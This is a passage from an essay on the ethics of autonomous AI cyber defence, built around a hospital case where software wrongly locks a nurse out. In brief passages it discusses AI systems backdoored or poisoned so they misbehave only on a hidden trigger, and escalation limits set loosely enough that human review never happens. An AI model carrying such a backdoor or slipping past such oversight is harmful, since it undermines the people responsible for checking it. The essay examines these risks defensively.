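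The word "reasons" is also ambiguous in the account, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve this. Reasons can be the considerations that actually motivate people or the ones that should. A head of security who mainly fears blame for a ransomware attack might want to disable every doubtful user account, and software that did so would track that motive perfectly.

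Control does not make an action right either. An employer who deliberately used lockouts to harass a union organiser could meet both conditions.

### Relying on software without trusting it

A head of security's understanding of an autonomous defence system may be out of date within months. Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argue in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (2019) that organisations should not trust AI with cyber defence, although they can rely on it. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done. Organisations that rely on AI keep some control, above all the power to stop the system.

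A system's good record normally justifies trust in it, but an attacker may have tampered with the system in a way that has no effect until a hidden trigger appears. In one study of an AI system that set drug doses, adding 8% erroneous data could change the doses of half the patients by about 75%.

Taddeo and colleagues set three requirements for critical systems. Suppliers should develop the models and manage the training data themselves, train the models against simulated attacks, and keep an identical copy running in a controlled environment. If the live system behaves differently from the copy, someone may have tampered with it. Taddeo and colleagues would decide case by case how large a difference should raise an alarm, but they think a threshold of zero may be workable for systems that meet the other two requirements.

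Comparing the system with its copy cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. If the training data included hardly any day nurses covering night shifts, both would lock such a nurse out and the comparison would show no difference. Both versions would also share a fault if an attacker had corrupted the training data before the supplier made the copy.

Requiring in-house development has also become harder, because many cyber defence products now use a language model that another company trained. Taddeo and colleagues accept that their requirements may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, but want national security and defence systems to meet them in full.

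### Is the lockout justified?

The principles of necessity and proportionality can help decide whether a defensive action is justified. In international law, they also limit what states may do to defend themselves by cyber means, as *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) explains. Work on the ethics of surveillance is a closer guide for much smaller actions, such as a hospital disabling an account.

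Macnish (2015), in *An Eye for an Eye*, distinguishes proportionality from necessity. Proportionality depends on how an act's harms compare with its benefits, while necessity depends on whether a less harmful act would achieve the same end. Macnish imagines a superstitious attacker who would give up if the victim said "abracadabra" three times. Killing the attacker in self-defence might be proportionate, but it would be unnecessary.

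Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen the nurse's account. A successful theft would do 100 units of harm, wrongly locking the nurse out would do 10, and asking the real nurse for a second proof of identity would do 0.5. The second check would stop 90% of thieves.

| Response | Expected harm from theft | Expected harm from the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
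| Ask for a second proof of identity | 3 | 0.35 | 3.35 |
| Disable the account | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Disabling the account does much less harm than doing nothing, so it could be proportionate, but it seems unnecessary because the identity check does even less harm. However, the check lets one thief in ten through, so it arguably does not achieve quite the same end. An ethical framework has to specify how much protection an organisation should give up for a gentler response.

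Macnish also draws on Thomas Hurka's work on war to limit which benefits count. They must belong to the cause that justified acting, and Macnish says they should exceed the harms by a significant margin. The Second World War revived the American economy, but that was not part of the case for fighting it. Likewise, the hospital may count the protection of patients, staff and their data in favour of a lockout, but not a lower insurance premium.

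*The teleological account of proportional surveillance* defends the simpler view that only necessity is needed and proportionality is at most a coarse filter to apply first. In the table, necessity alone gives a sensible answer if doing nothing counts as an alternative. But a coarse filter is useful for automatic defence because people can apply it in advance. For example, they can rule out disabling every account in intensive care without knowing the details of any attack.

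### What existing frameworks leave open

Kang and colleagues' SecODD and Ghanem's five criteria already help an organisation decide which actions to permit. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four broader principles for machine-speed defence: bounded autonomy, escalation to people, auditability and cross-border coordination. Their bounded autonomy is a form of action envelope that sets time limits, lists equipment the software must never alter and defines a safe state to fall back on.

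Their escalation rule is more distinctive. The software must call a person and restrict its own actions if any one of these conditions is true:

t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t appears to be how long the software has been acting alone, and externality is its effect on other organisations. T and the three τ terms are the limits. Yazdinejad and colleagues give no values for them, which is reasonable because a power grid and a shop need different ones. But an operator who sets the limits loosely enough can follow the rule without ever escalating to a human. Yazdinejad and colleagues also suggest measuring unnecessary and missed escalations, but don't say how many are acceptable.

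The nurse's lockout would probably not trigger the rule. It takes less than a second, the software's confidence level is high, and the effects stay inside the hospital. Only the risk condition could apply, and only if someone had included risk to patients in the estimate. Yazdinejad and colleagues give unbalanced electrical load and disrupted service as examples of risk, and one disabled account would hardly count as disrupted service.

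The joint report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute sets out six requirements for trustworthy software. It also recommends that policymakers set targets for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be before it may make decisions of a given risk, but leaves those targets to future guidance. It envisages people working as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors", but none of these roles represents people whom an agent locks out.

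| Framework | Main requirements | What it leaves unset | People monitored or wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazdinejad and colleagues | Limits, escalation, audit, cross-border coordination | The four escalation limits and acceptable error rates | No notice or appeal |
| CSET | Six properties of the software | Targets for authorising an agent | Logs can help show whether an action was lawful and proportionate, but the six properties include no appeal |
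| Taddeo and colleagues | In-house development, adversarial training, constant monitoring | How far the system may diverge from its copy | Not addressed in the three requirements |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking and tracing | How responsive is enough, and whose reasons count | Protected if their interests count among the relevant reasons |

Notice and appeal are a matter of fairness, but they would also make the defence more accurate. The nurse knows within a minute that the lockout is wrong, probably before any analyst does, so an organisation that makes it hard to complain will be slower to discover its own errors.

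### What an organisation would have to write down

The gaps in these frameworks suggest nine things that an organisation has to specify before its software acts, each in a form that someone can check. The hospital's figures are illustrative, and a bank would choose different ones.

| What to fix | How to check it | What the hospital might write |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions and targets | Number of actions outside the list | None; the software may ask for a second proof of identity, but may not disable the account of anyone on shift on a ward |
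| Tolerated error | Wrong actions a month, by group of staff | At most two, and no group above twice the average rate |
| Override window | Time from the action to restored access, in night-time drills | Within 15 minutes in 19 drills out of 20 |
| Evidence kept | Share of randomly chosen actions that an outsider can reconstruct | 19 out of 20, including the source of any shared warning |
| Who answers | How well the named person predicts the software's actions in test cases | The head of security, at least 9 out of 10 |
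| Limits on data and reuse | Days kept; number of uses outside security | 180 days; no use in appraisals |
| Correction of shared errors | Time until the hospital removes the block, tells the source and confirms that other recipients have removed it | One hour, four hours and one day |
| Notice and redress | Time until the person knows, and until they reach someone who can reverse the action | One minute and five minutes, at any hour |
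| Review dates | Number of permissions in use after they expire | None; review every six months, after each new model and after any harm to a patient |

The prediction test checks part of the tracing condition. A head of security who cannot say what the software would do to a day nurse covering a night shift does not understand the rule well enough to answer for it. It is harder to measure whether someone really accepts responsibility, and a signature is weak evidence of that.

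To check whether errors stay within the tolerated rate, the hospital could count wrong lockouts, but three months without one would show only that the true rate is probably below about one a month. The hospital would need more time, or deliberate tests, to learn whether a small group has a much higher rate.

### One night on the ward

A nurse who normally works days is covering a night shift for a sick colleague. At 02:10 the nurse checks work email on a phone. The mobile network routes thousands of customers' traffic through one internet address, which another organisation listed as malicious after one of those customers attacked its systems. The defence software detects a login from a listed address at an unusual hour and disables the nurse's account on every system. The nurse can no longer open the medicine chart of a patient who needs an urgent dose at 02:30.

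Suppose one login in 100,000 comes from a thief. If the listed address multiplies the odds of theft by 100 and the unusual hour multiplies them by 20, the odds are still 1 to 50, or a chance of about 2%. In the same units of harm as before, disabling the account now has an expected harm of 9.8, compared with 2 for doing nothing and about 0.7 for the identity check, so the lockout was unnecessary and disproportionate.

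The hospital's list of permitted actions would have prevented it. The software would have needed data showing that the nurse was on shift, so the hospital would have had to give it more information about staff. The hospital could limit this information by having the rota system return only yes or no when the software checks whether someone is working now. A yes would also have explained the unusual hour and reduced the chance of theft to about 0.1%.

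Without that safeguard, whether the patient gets the dose on time depends on the override window. The nurse first assumes the password is wrong and tries it several times, which looks even more like an attack. At 02:13 the nurse rings the help desk and waits eight minutes. An analyst needs ten minutes to check the case and five to restore the account, so the nurse gets the chart at 02:36, six minutes after the dose was due. An emergency login on the ward would have opened the chart within a minute or two.

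Prompt notice would have saved the nurse from guessing. But if someone had stolen the account, a message to the phone might have warned the thief. The software could more safely notify the nurse in charge of the ward, although that colleague would then learn that the account is under suspicion.

The analyst needs to see that a shared warning contributed to the lockout. Otherwise the software may disable the account again the next time the phone checks for email. The hospital should stop treating the address as a sign of theft and tell the sharing body, so that other hospitals do not lock out their own staff. It should also remove the false alert from the nurse's risk score.

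Who is responsible depends on what each person knew and could have checked:

- If the head of security foresaw cases like this and approved the rule without a backup, they are responsible for the result.
- If they never asked how the rule would affect people covering unfamiliar shifts, they are responsible for failing to check. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about a pilot who does not make sure beforehand that the aircraft's systems will allow proper control.
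- If the supplier concealed the weakness, most of the responsibility moves to the supplier.
- The analyst who listed the address could not have known about the ward, but may be at fault for not noting that thousands of people shared the address.

If all of them took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, as Matthias warned. The hospital would still owe the nurse and the patient an explanation, and have to correct the record and the rule. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so compensation need not wait until someone is found at fault.

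### Where reasonable people differ

People could agree on every item in the specification and still choose different values. For example, they could disagree about how to weigh one person's lockout against many people's safety. Suppose the original rule prevents one serious attack and causes 240 wrong lockouts over ten years. Someone who adds up harms and benefits will accept the rule if the benefits are greater.

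Macnish objects to this kind of addition because small benefits to enough people could then outweigh the deaths of a few. On that view, preventing the leak of 200,000 patients' appointment dates might not justify making one patient miss an urgent dose. But an attack that closed the hospital for a week would make many patients miss urgent treatment. When the harm is grave on both sides, the number of patients harmed seems to matter again, and people may disagree mostly about how likely such an attack is.

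Another disagreement is whether consent in advance is enough. Staff could accept the rule when they join, and it protects them too. But that protection may not be worth the risk for people who are wrongly locked out more often, even if it is for most staff. If the hospital has 6,000 staff and 24 wrong lockouts a year, the average risk is 0.4% a year. If half of those lockouts fall on 200 people who often cover unfamiliar shifts, their risk is 6%, about 30 times everyone else's.

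It can be reasonable to consent to a type of act, as a patient does when agreeing to an operation without approving every cut. But the surgeon has to explain the risks, and the patient can usually refuse. The nurse's consent would carry more weight if the hospital disclosed the error rate for people who work similar shifts and let them object without risking their jobs. The patient waiting for the medicine never agreed to the rule.

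People also disagree about who may widen the action envelope. The security team knows most about attacks, but ward staff know how a lockout affects patients. Thumfart (2022) argues that exceptional security measures should always involve those directly affected by the threat, which here would include nurses and patients. It seems just as important to involve the people the defence itself may harm, who in a hospital are often the same people.

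Consultation can take weeks, but during an attack the head of security may need to widen the range of actions the system can take without approval within minutes. The hospital could allow this for four hours at a time and have ward representatives review the decision the next day. But if it renews the emergency permission every four hours for a month, it has in effect changed the rule without consulting anyone.

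Letting wards narrow the envelope is also risky, because an attacker who gets into an exempt ward may spread to the rest of the hospital. One reasonable arrangement would let a ward veto a permanent widening that affects its own staff, but require the security team's agreement before the ward could opt out of existing protections.
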